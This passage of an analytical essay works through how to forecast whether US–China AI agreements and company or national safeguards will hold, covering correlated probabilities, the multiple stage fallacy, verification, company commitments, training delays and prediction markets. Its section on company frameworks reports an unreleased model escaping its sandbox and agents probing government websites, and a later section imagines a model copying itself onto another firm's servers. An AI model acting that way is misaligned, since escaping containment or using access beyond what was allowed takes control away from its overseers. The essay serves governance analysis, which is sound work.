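A surviving deal therefore has about a 9 percent chance of declining each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is 0.625<sup>2</sup>, or about 39 percent. Lifland's full range gives 36 to 42 percent. About 6 percent of deals would last thirty years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades.

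The yearly risk need not be constant. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A puts the chance of decline within ten years at about 48 percent, so 52 percent of deals would survive, rather than the 39 percent implied by a constant risk. Combined with the five-year estimate, this implies that about 83 percent of the deals that reached their fifth year would also reach their tenth, a yearly risk of under 4 percent. *Plan A by AI 2040* offers a reason the risk would fall: AI tools for enforcement would be weak at first but would get much better, and reliable lie detection would make cheating very hard. A treaty that stopped AI progress altogether might never get those tools.

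A deal that collapses after six years has still given people six years of extra time. At a constant 9 percent annual risk of collapse, a deal would last on average for about six and a half of its first ten years. Whether that is long enough depends on how long the danger lasts and what people do with the time.

Multiplying the illustrative 15 percent by the 39 percent chance that an agreement survives ten years gives about 6 percent. But Guest and Lifland were considering different agreements. The fear that made two rivals sign a treaty might also make them keep it, in which case 39 percent is too low once they have signed.

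### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the six links a 70 percent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all six hold is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 percent.

Now suppose that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, leaders are truly afraid of superintelligence, and every link has a 95 percent chance of holding. In the other they are not, and every link has a 45 percent chance. Each link taken alone still has a 70 percent chance, because that is the average of 95 and 45. But the chance that all six hold is now

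0.5 × 0.95<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.45<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.37

The true chance of success is 37 percent, three times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the world with frightened leaders, where all the steps succeed together about 74 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in the other world.

The multiplication rule gives the same 37 percent if the forecaster uses the right chance for each link, instead of 70 percent for all six. When the first link holds, the world is more likely to be the favorable kind, so the second link's chance rises to 79 percent. As each further link holds, the chance of the next rises again, to 86, 90, 93 and 94 percent.

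Success at one step can also make another less likely. Suppose a draft treaty has a 50 percent chance of including strict inspections and a 50 percent chance of being signed. Multiplying gives a 25 percent chance of a signed treaty with strict inspections. But if governments would sign a text with inspections only 30 percent of the time, and one without them 70 percent of the time, the correct chance is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. The Baruch Plan's penalties created this kind of conflict. A forecaster who knows only that the steps affect each other therefore can't tell whether the simple product is too low or too high.

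### Routes left out of the calculation

Guest's 60 and 70 percent apply to one path, where the United States first reaches an understanding with its allies and then approaches China. Guest thought this was the most promising format but gave it only a 50 percent chance of being the easiest, compared with 30 percent for direct talks between the United States and China. If direct talks had a 20 percent chance of starting after the first path failed, the chance of serious negotiations would rise from 42 percent to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 54 percent.

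The number of routes to success also depends on the goal. A forecast of whether any governance framework will prevent a catastrophe has to include national laws, which a forecast about a particular treaty can leave out.

Forecasters can also overestimate the chance of success by listing many alternative routes to it, an error that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes in its title. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65 percent. But if every route requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously, and there is only a 20 percent chance that they will, the total cannot exceed 20 percent.

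### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through, gave each a 50 percent chance, and multiplied them to get 1.6 percent (0.5<sup>6</sup>). Trump won the nomination. After the fourth stage, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would get through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

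Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue against the whole method. Silver's estimates for the late stages probably described the Trump of 2015, not a candidate who had already won four times. Even forecasters who know they should assume the earlier successes tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. They also forget other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid very high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

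For example, if a forecaster divides a step with a 70 percent chance in two, each half needs about an 84 percent chance to keep the total at 70 percent. A forecaster who thinks 84 percent is too high and gives each half 70 percent ends up with 49 percent for the same event. With six steps, even a 50 percent chance of success requires an average of about 89 percent per step. Few people would give estimates that high for all six steps of a treaty on superintelligence, whatever they thought of its overall chances.

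The estimates Yudkowsky criticized included Jeff Kaufman's for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that the alternative routes people had suggested were much less likely than the main one. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

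In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divided the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less into ten steps. They gave the steps chances from 16 to 95 percent and multiplied them to get a 0.4 percent chance by 2043. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover most routes because they did not assume any particular algorithm. They had also adjusted their estimates to take the earlier steps into account. For instance, they thought governments would be more likely to regulate AI, and countries more likely to go to war, if AGI were close.

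These are the right checks, but they do not prove the inputs are good. AI has since advanced far faster than one would expect from an estimate of 0.4 percent, although the deadline is still 16 years away.

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so Yudkowsky goes too far in advising people never to reason this way. His objection really applies to the numbers people put into it. A forecaster can test those numbers by also estimating the whole event directly, then working out why the two answers differ. For a strict AI treaty, a direct estimate might start from the 8 percent that Laplace's rule gave for ten failures. The 6 percent reached above is conditional on widespread alarm and a strong push, and the 8 percent is not, so the two estimates agree less than they seem to. Without those conditions, the 6 percent could be much lower.

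### Writing the story in which the plan works

A forecaster can only multiply the probabilities of steps they have thought of. Scenario scrutiny, which tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works, is one way to find the steps they missed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the writer should keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is doing what best serves their interests given what the others are doing.

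Some proposals fail quickly when someone tries to spell out how they would work. Someone who wants the United States to beat China to advanced AI has to say what it would do with a one-year lead while China starts a crash program to catch up. Someone who wants AI companies to be liable for harm has to say how that would help when a company suspects its newest system is dangerous but has a Chinese rival two months behind. Liability might still help as part of a larger package, but it would not solve the problem in that situation.

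The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It had written that the United States and China agreed to a pause, then realized that much of the technology for verifying the agreement did not exist. It added a crash program for verification earlier in the story and changed what it recommends governments do now.

A story has no probabilities, however, so its readers cannot tell which parts the writer is sure of or which parts the plan depends on. Each added detail makes the story less likely, yet people tend to find an event more likely when they can picture it easily. The AI Futures Project acknowledges these problems and treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint in a construction bid. One reader of its post also objected that the equilibrium test assumes governments follow their interests, when some leaders act on ego or whim.

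A plan can have a good chance of success even if any detailed story of how it succeeds is unlikely. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who at first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right" for Plan A to work, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz adds that any future, including the real one, will contain unlikely events. That is true, but it only answers the objection for details that could have gone differently without harming the plan. If the plan requires an unlikely event, the low probability of that event should be included in the product.

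### Verification without a bargain

Plan A sets out verification in detail. The companies that make advanced chips are in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Plan A estimates that inspectors could also trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

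Friedman thinks this makes the plan look more achievable than it is. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A attracts China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, the terms Washington would be least willing to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

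Suppose the United States would sign only if it kept a lead of at least six months, and China would sign only if that lead fell below three months. Perfect verification would let both sides measure the lead exactly, but no deal would satisfy them both. Monitoring can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but the country needs a separate reason to want one and to stay in after its leaders or its relative power have changed.

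Friedman also doubts that either government could do its part. An American president cannot reorganize private laboratories and data centers alone, because Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate must consent to treaties. China's government can direct industry but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Plan A's own assessment acknowledges that many of the verification systems do not exist yet.

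*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. Under mutually assured compute destruction, either country could destroy the other's data centers but would lose its own. Yet when the two disagree in the scenario about whether to allow a new training method, their presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. Before making its economy so vulnerable, a government would want to know how it could settle such a dispute. Nuclear deterrence also has a fairly clear alarm, because radar can detect missiles, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

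One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. This author also argued that even a loose arrangement would be a large improvement on the present race. That may be true, but a deal can be better for both countries than a race and still fail because they cannot agree on its terms.

Mowshowitz agrees that an acceptable deal would be hard to find and may not exist. But peace treaties have often contained concessions that looked impossible until the signing, and the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to adopt measures that few people had thought possible. When both sides have much to gain, they may find a trade. The United States could also offer concessions on other matters in exchange for an agreement, and Guest thought such offers could bring in a country that was not itself worried about AI.

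The objection therefore lowers the estimate for Plan A without showing that it is hopeless. It applies most strongly to the first step, agreement, and to how long a deal would last. Better verification helps with both when the parties fear cheating, and Guest saw disputes over inspections as a likely reason for talks to fail. It helps little when the parties are worried about who ends up ahead. If the chance of agreement stays at 10 percent, raising the chance of adequate verification from 50 to 90 percent raises the product of the two only from 5 to 9 percent.

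Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and treat something like Plan A as a distant possibility. That path has more steps, so the chance of completing all of them might be no higher. But a crisis hotline or a shared test for dangerous capabilities could be useful even if the two countries never agreed on anything else.

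## Estimating whether company and national safeguards will hold

A company can adopt a safety policy, and a country can pass a law, without a rival government's agreement, which makes these safeguards much easier to adopt than a treaty. But the company or country can usually also drop them on its own. A forecaster therefore has to ask who can change the rule, who checks whether anyone follows it, and what happens to those who break it.

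| Safeguard | Who can change it | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment to a government | The company | Often nobody | Bad publicity |
| Company safety framework (a policy on which dangers to test for and what protections to require) | The company | Its own staff, sometimes invited outsiders | Bad publicity, resignations |
| Oversight board or trust | Whoever can amend the company's charter | Its own members | Members may replace directors or managers |
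| Testing by a government safety institute | The government, or a company that declines to take part | The institute | Usually none |
| National law | The legislature | A regulator and the courts | Fines or court orders |

A law is not always a strong deterrent. California's act on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

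### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what the models could do, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments. This is weak evidence that they will last, because there is little reason to withdraw a promise that nobody enforces.

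*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia, which have both signed this year's White House accord.

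The 53 percent figure is roughly the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm, which may differ from the share the companies kept. A company got a zero whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security details secret. Some of the companies with a zero for weight security hardly develop models at all, so the commitment made little sense for them. These problems make the scores too low as a measure of compliance, but relying on companies' own documents could make them too high. The scores also don't show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising.

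Wang and colleagues say much of the uncertainty arose because the White House worded the commitments vaguely and gave nobody the job of monitoring the results. They recommend that future commitments fit each company's role, state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, and require a public report, perhaps after six months.

### Frameworks weakened and frameworks kept

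A company can also meet a commitment by first narrowing it. Anthropic's safety framework requires stronger protections as its models become more dangerous. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that it had put the protections for a level called ASL-3 in place, the company changed that level's security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees might have such access. A forecaster who had asked only whether Anthropic would meet its own standard would have answered yes and missed the change. To avoid this, the question should specify the text of the framework on a given date.

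Some companies' safety frameworks specify when the company may relax its safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic's framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous capability threshold without those safeguards. The chance that Anthropic keeps them therefore depends partly on what its least careful competitor does.

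The record from the second half of 2026 is more encouraging. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again from September 20 to October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited internet access, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that AI agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release that model in October, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

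On November 30, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

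OpenAI's two pauses show that it will stop training after something has gone wrong, but not that it will stop beforehand. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay. Leaders at both companies made these decisions without any law requiring them to, so the delays are better evidence about those leaders than about how firmly a written framework would bind their successors. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though there may have been other reasons for the rise.

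Amodei argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that means a short-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. A forecaster can learn much about the company's next decision only from sacrifices it could have avoided.

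Companies can also make their rules stricter. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It called full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) an "aspirational north star". By mid-November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. Unlike the September aspiration, which gave outsiders nothing to check, the November rule at least describes an event that either happens or does not.

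### Why a six-week delay may buy only two or three days

Anthropic appears to be keeping its promise to delay pretraining. However, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research, so each better system speeds up the development of the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that the group forecasts it would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. There is some evidence that the loop has started. The nonprofit METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice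 as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

Anthropic's delay postpones one training run, but its researchers can spend the six weeks running experiments, finding better algorithms and improving existing models, with help from the best AI they already have. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they have learned since November, which makes up most of the lost time. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers if it had been ready six weeks earlier. Losing 2.5 days out of 42 is like doing research about 6 percent more slowly during the delay.

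The group estimates that measures that slow the research itself would have much larger effects. One is a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. Another, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
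|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would cause a delay of a year. In their example, a company without a cap spends 64 percent of its computing power on this research.

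A short wait before researchers can use each new model can slow AI progress more than a longer delay in pretraining, because the wait applies to every model. Researchers always work with a slightly older assistant, so each generation arrives later and the lost time adds up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain, because in this model the older assistant is only slightly worse than the new one. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, but the estimates assume that the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

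*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining the two if politics allows, since caps work immediately and lags have more effect later. Both require someone to check how a company uses its chips. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

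A delay is also more effective if competitors delay too. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If another company would have reached a dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay does not change when that capability first exists.

The estimate of two to three days depends heavily on how much progress requires new pretrained models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing models are good enough, with further training, to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If the next big advance instead has to wait for the next pretraining run, the delay could be much closer to six weeks. Larsen and colleagues also warn that a company that keeps finding better algorithms while it limits pretraining builds up unused progress. The company could then catch up very quickly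 once the limit ended, or a thief could use the algorithms sooner.

The estimate also leaves out the purpose Amodei gave for the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the danger even if the new capabilities arrive on almost the same date. In the model, the delay postpones the capabilities only slightly, which is a good reason not to count it as a slowdown. Its effect on security and alignment needs a separate estimate.

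### Incidents that no company can handle alone

An incident could get out of control even if every company followed its own framework. Suppose a model copies itself onto another firm's servers but cannot improve itself further. The developer knows how the model behaves, the cloud provider can shut down the machines, and the government may have to warn hospitals or power companies. Mengesha found that existing frameworks focus on what each developer will do before it trains or releases a model. They have no explicit triggers or procedures for several such incidents, including a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. The people responsible might have to discuss a joint response for the first time during the emergency.

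Other dangerous fields have rules for reporting and describing emergencies. International health regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common scale for nuclear incidents. AI companies have less reason to prepare because everyone benefits from a coordinated response, while the company that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby pays for it. A vague policy also leaves managers free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

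Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find plans that conflict or tasks that nobody has taken on. A filed plan is only a promise, so companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. That would probably require a law, though sharing plans voluntarily could help in the meantime. Until something like this exists, high scores for individual companies are poor evidence that they could contain an incident together.

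### From the facts to a probability

A forecaster can turn facts like these into an estimate by answering seven questions about a commitment:

1. What exactly has to happen, and by when?
2. Who can change or drop the commitment, and would outsiders notice?
3. Who checks, and do they publish what they find?
4. What does keeping the commitment cost, and what does breaking it cost?
5. How often have the same organizations kept similar promises?
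6. Does success depend on several organizations, and could one cause make them all fail?
7. If they keep the commitment, what will happen that would not have happened anyway?

Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The commitment is fairly specific, although "hire" could mean anything from signing a contract to starting an audit. The administration's AI task force set the deadline with the companies, so people would notice if they dropped the promise. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. But hiring an auditor costs these companies very little, and missing the deadline would annoy the White House.

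Five of the six companies also signed the 2023 commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored at least 60 percent on them, and most of those commitments were vaguer and harder to meet than hiring an auditor, so a reasonable estimate might be that each company has a 90 percent chance of hiring one on time.

If the six decisions were independent, the chance that all six companies meet the deadline would be 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 percent. But they share a cause, pressure from the White House. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the pressure continues, in which case each company has a 97 percent chance of meeting the deadline, and that otherwise each has a 62 percent chance. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance that all six succeed is now

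0.8 × 0.97<sup>6</sup> + 0.2 × 0.62<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.68

The seventh question leads to a much lower number. Suppose one of the companies has a serious flaw in its safety controls. For its auditor to make a difference, the company has to hire one (90 percent), the auditor needs enough access and skill to find the flaw (say 50 percent), and the company has to fix it even if that delays a product (40 percent). The chance that the company would not have found and fixed the flaw anyway might be 50 percent, since OpenAI paused its training twice before the accord was signed. The result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9 percent. Auditors hired late would add a little to it.

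All four inputs are judgments, and the middle two have hardly any evidence yet. If the company hires its auditor on time, the estimate rises only from 9 to 10 percent. If it also publishes a contract that gives the auditor full access, a forecaster could raise the chance of finding the flaw from 50 to 90 percent, which would raise the estimate to 18 percent.

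## How far a low estimate can be trusted

The estimate of a 9 percent chance that an outside auditor would make a difference came from four judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably have chosen different ones. When many people's estimates are combined, the result depends less on any one person's judgment. Crowds, expert panels and betting markets have all produced forecasts of AI agreements.

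### Crowds, panels and markets

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability for a question and revise it later. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and scores the forecasters once the outcome is clear. Expert panels work similarly, but the organizers choose who takes part. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP.

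In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. If the price is 9 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 15 percent chance can expect to profit by buying, and someone who thinks it has a 5 percent chance can expect to profit by selling. The trading price serves as the market's probability. More bettors make a market more accurate, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), and public markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars a month. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that they may not cover the right questions, such as whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race. Manifold, where people bet play money, has markets on AI treaties, but some have ten traders or fewer.

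The forecast closest to our subject is Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In October 2024 the Metaculus crowd put the chance of such a treaty at 20 percent by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 37 percent by 2040. In mid-2025 the figures were 19, 30 and 40 percent. By October 2025 the first two had fallen to 16 and 25 percent. "By 2030" seems to mean before January 1, 2030, since Metaculus settled the 2025 question on January 1, 2025. The October 2025 figures came from about 22 people and predate all three of this year's meetings between Trump and Xi.

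Metaculus has a nearly identical question about whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. In December 2024 its forecasters put the chance at 35, 58 and 70 percent for the same three dates, and by October 2025 their estimates had fallen to 26, 40 and 50 percent. Signing should be more likely than becoming a party, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. A few newcomers can also move the median a long way in a crowd of about 26 people. After a workshop on AI policy in which five or six people answered each question, Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute) warned that their forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

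### Which event the number describes

Most of the differences between published forecasts have a simpler explanation, which is that they describe different events.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | By 2030 | 50% | Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, mid-2026 |
| At least three G7 countries take part in a new international AI safety organization | Before 2029 | 35% | Metaculus, 86 people |
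| The US and China sign any treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 26% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| The US and China are parties to such a treaty | Before 2030 | 16% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| An international moratorium on frontier AGI development, with serious enforcement | Before 2034 | 23% | Manifold, 9 traders, March 2026 |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
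| The US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research to reduce extinction risk | Before 2027 | 6% | Manifold, 10 traders, March 2026 |

A treaty that only made countries report their largest training runs might count as monitoring AI development, but it would not slow it. An agreement to limit frontier development is closer to what Scher and colleagues want, and the crowd gave it a 9 percent chance. It would also have to last. If it had the 62.5 percent chance of surviving five years that Lifland's estimate implies, the chance of getting an agreement that lasted five years would be under 6 percent. Guest's 42 percent was the chance that serious negotiations would start, assuming widespread alarm. The estimates of 26, 9 and 42 percent are for different outcomes, so they need not conflict.

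The 23 percent for an enforced moratorium looks high beside the 9 percent, though its deadline is five years later. It is weak evidence, because the market had only nine traders. The market in the last row fell from 9 percent to 6 percent in three days, while the number of traders rose from six to ten.

Small details in a question's wording also matter. The panel's 50 percent comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Many people would call that a government restricting AI on safety grounds, but it did not count under the survey's wording because Anthropic had already released the models.

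Some numbers look like probabilities but measure something else. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 362 people, most of them in North America. Asked how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 80 percent chose a score below 50, and the median was 29. That result is pessimistic, but it does not mean a 29 percent chance of success. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* found a similar problem in how the Forecasting Research Institute reported some of its panel's answers. The institute had presented them as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, but the panelists had predicted what share of their colleagues would later choose each scenario.

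A forecast that depends on a condition, such as widespread alarm, can be scored only if that condition is met. Metaculus once asked for the chance of a US–China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and the chance if it did not. The crowd's forecasts were 1 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The first condition was met, so Metaculus could score the first forecast but had to annul the second. If the alarm that Guest assumed never comes, nobody will find out whether 42 percent was a good estimate.

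### Checking a forecaster's record

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 5 percent of the events they call 5 percent likely happen. Checking this for unlikely events takes a long record, because most of them don't happen whether the true chance is 5 percent or 1 percent.

Suppose we want to know which of those two rates is right for a set of similar, independent proposals. A success is five times as likely at 5 percent as at 1 percent, so each success multiplies the odds in favor of 5 percent by five. Each failure multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Taking natural logarithms lets us add these effects instead of multiplying them, and the unit of evidence is then the nat. A success adds 1.609 nats and a failure subtracts 0.0412. If the true rate is 5 percent, the average evidence from one proposal is

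0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 ≈ 0.041 nats

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 in favor of the true success rate, when the candidates are 5 percent and 1 percent, takes ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, of evidence. If the true rate is 5 percent, that takes about 73 proposals on average. With 73 proposals, the odds would reach 20 to 1 only if at least four succeeded, which has about a 50 percent chance. If the true rate is 1 percent, each proposal provides less evidence, about 0.025 nats, so it takes about 121 proposals.

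No one has 73 independent proposals for treaties on advanced AI. The Metaculus forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2040 concern the same two governments, and one treaty in 2028 could settle all three, so they are not independent tests. Long-range forecasts also take decades to check. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, draws on research that began in 1988 and analysis they finished in 2022–2023.

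The usual scores make the problem worse. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. When an unlikely event fails to happen, a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025 and one of 1 percent scores 0.0001. Both are tiny compared with the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, so a forecaster's performance on ordinary questions far outweighs the difference. *Decoding the Atmosphere*, a paper on weather forecasting, reviews how Brier-type scores can be poorly suited to rare events. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, finds that other standard measures also break down as events become rarer.

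The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more extreme example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one forecaster never reports less than 1 percent. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

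Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one event in 100 has a true chance below 1 percent. If they answered the same questions, the logarithmic score would need only about 100,000 questions, including about 1,000 about events with a true chance below 1 percent. That is still far more than the history of treaties can provide.

AI systems could help build longer records, because they can answer far more questions than a person can. Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional human forecasters in parallel tournaments. With enough answers, we could learn whether a system's 1 percent forecasts are reliable in general, though not whether they are reliable for superintelligence treaties. Forecasters can also predict events with more even odds. Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, prefers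 midrange forecasts of quantities to yes-or-no questions about rare events. Someone who thinks verification is the main obstacle to a treaty could forecast how many data centers will admit foreign inspectors by 2028, and would learn something from the answer even if no treaty followed.

### What happened to earlier forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, outcomes are now known for 38 of the questions.

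The forecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The four surprises probably had a common cause, so they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four unrelated mistakes would be. But the same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply biased against new technology.

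A forecast of a treaty depends partly on a forecast of AI progress, but we cannot tell from this mistake which way to adjust the treaty forecast. Faster progress might frighten leaders into an agreement sooner, or leave them too little time to negotiate one.

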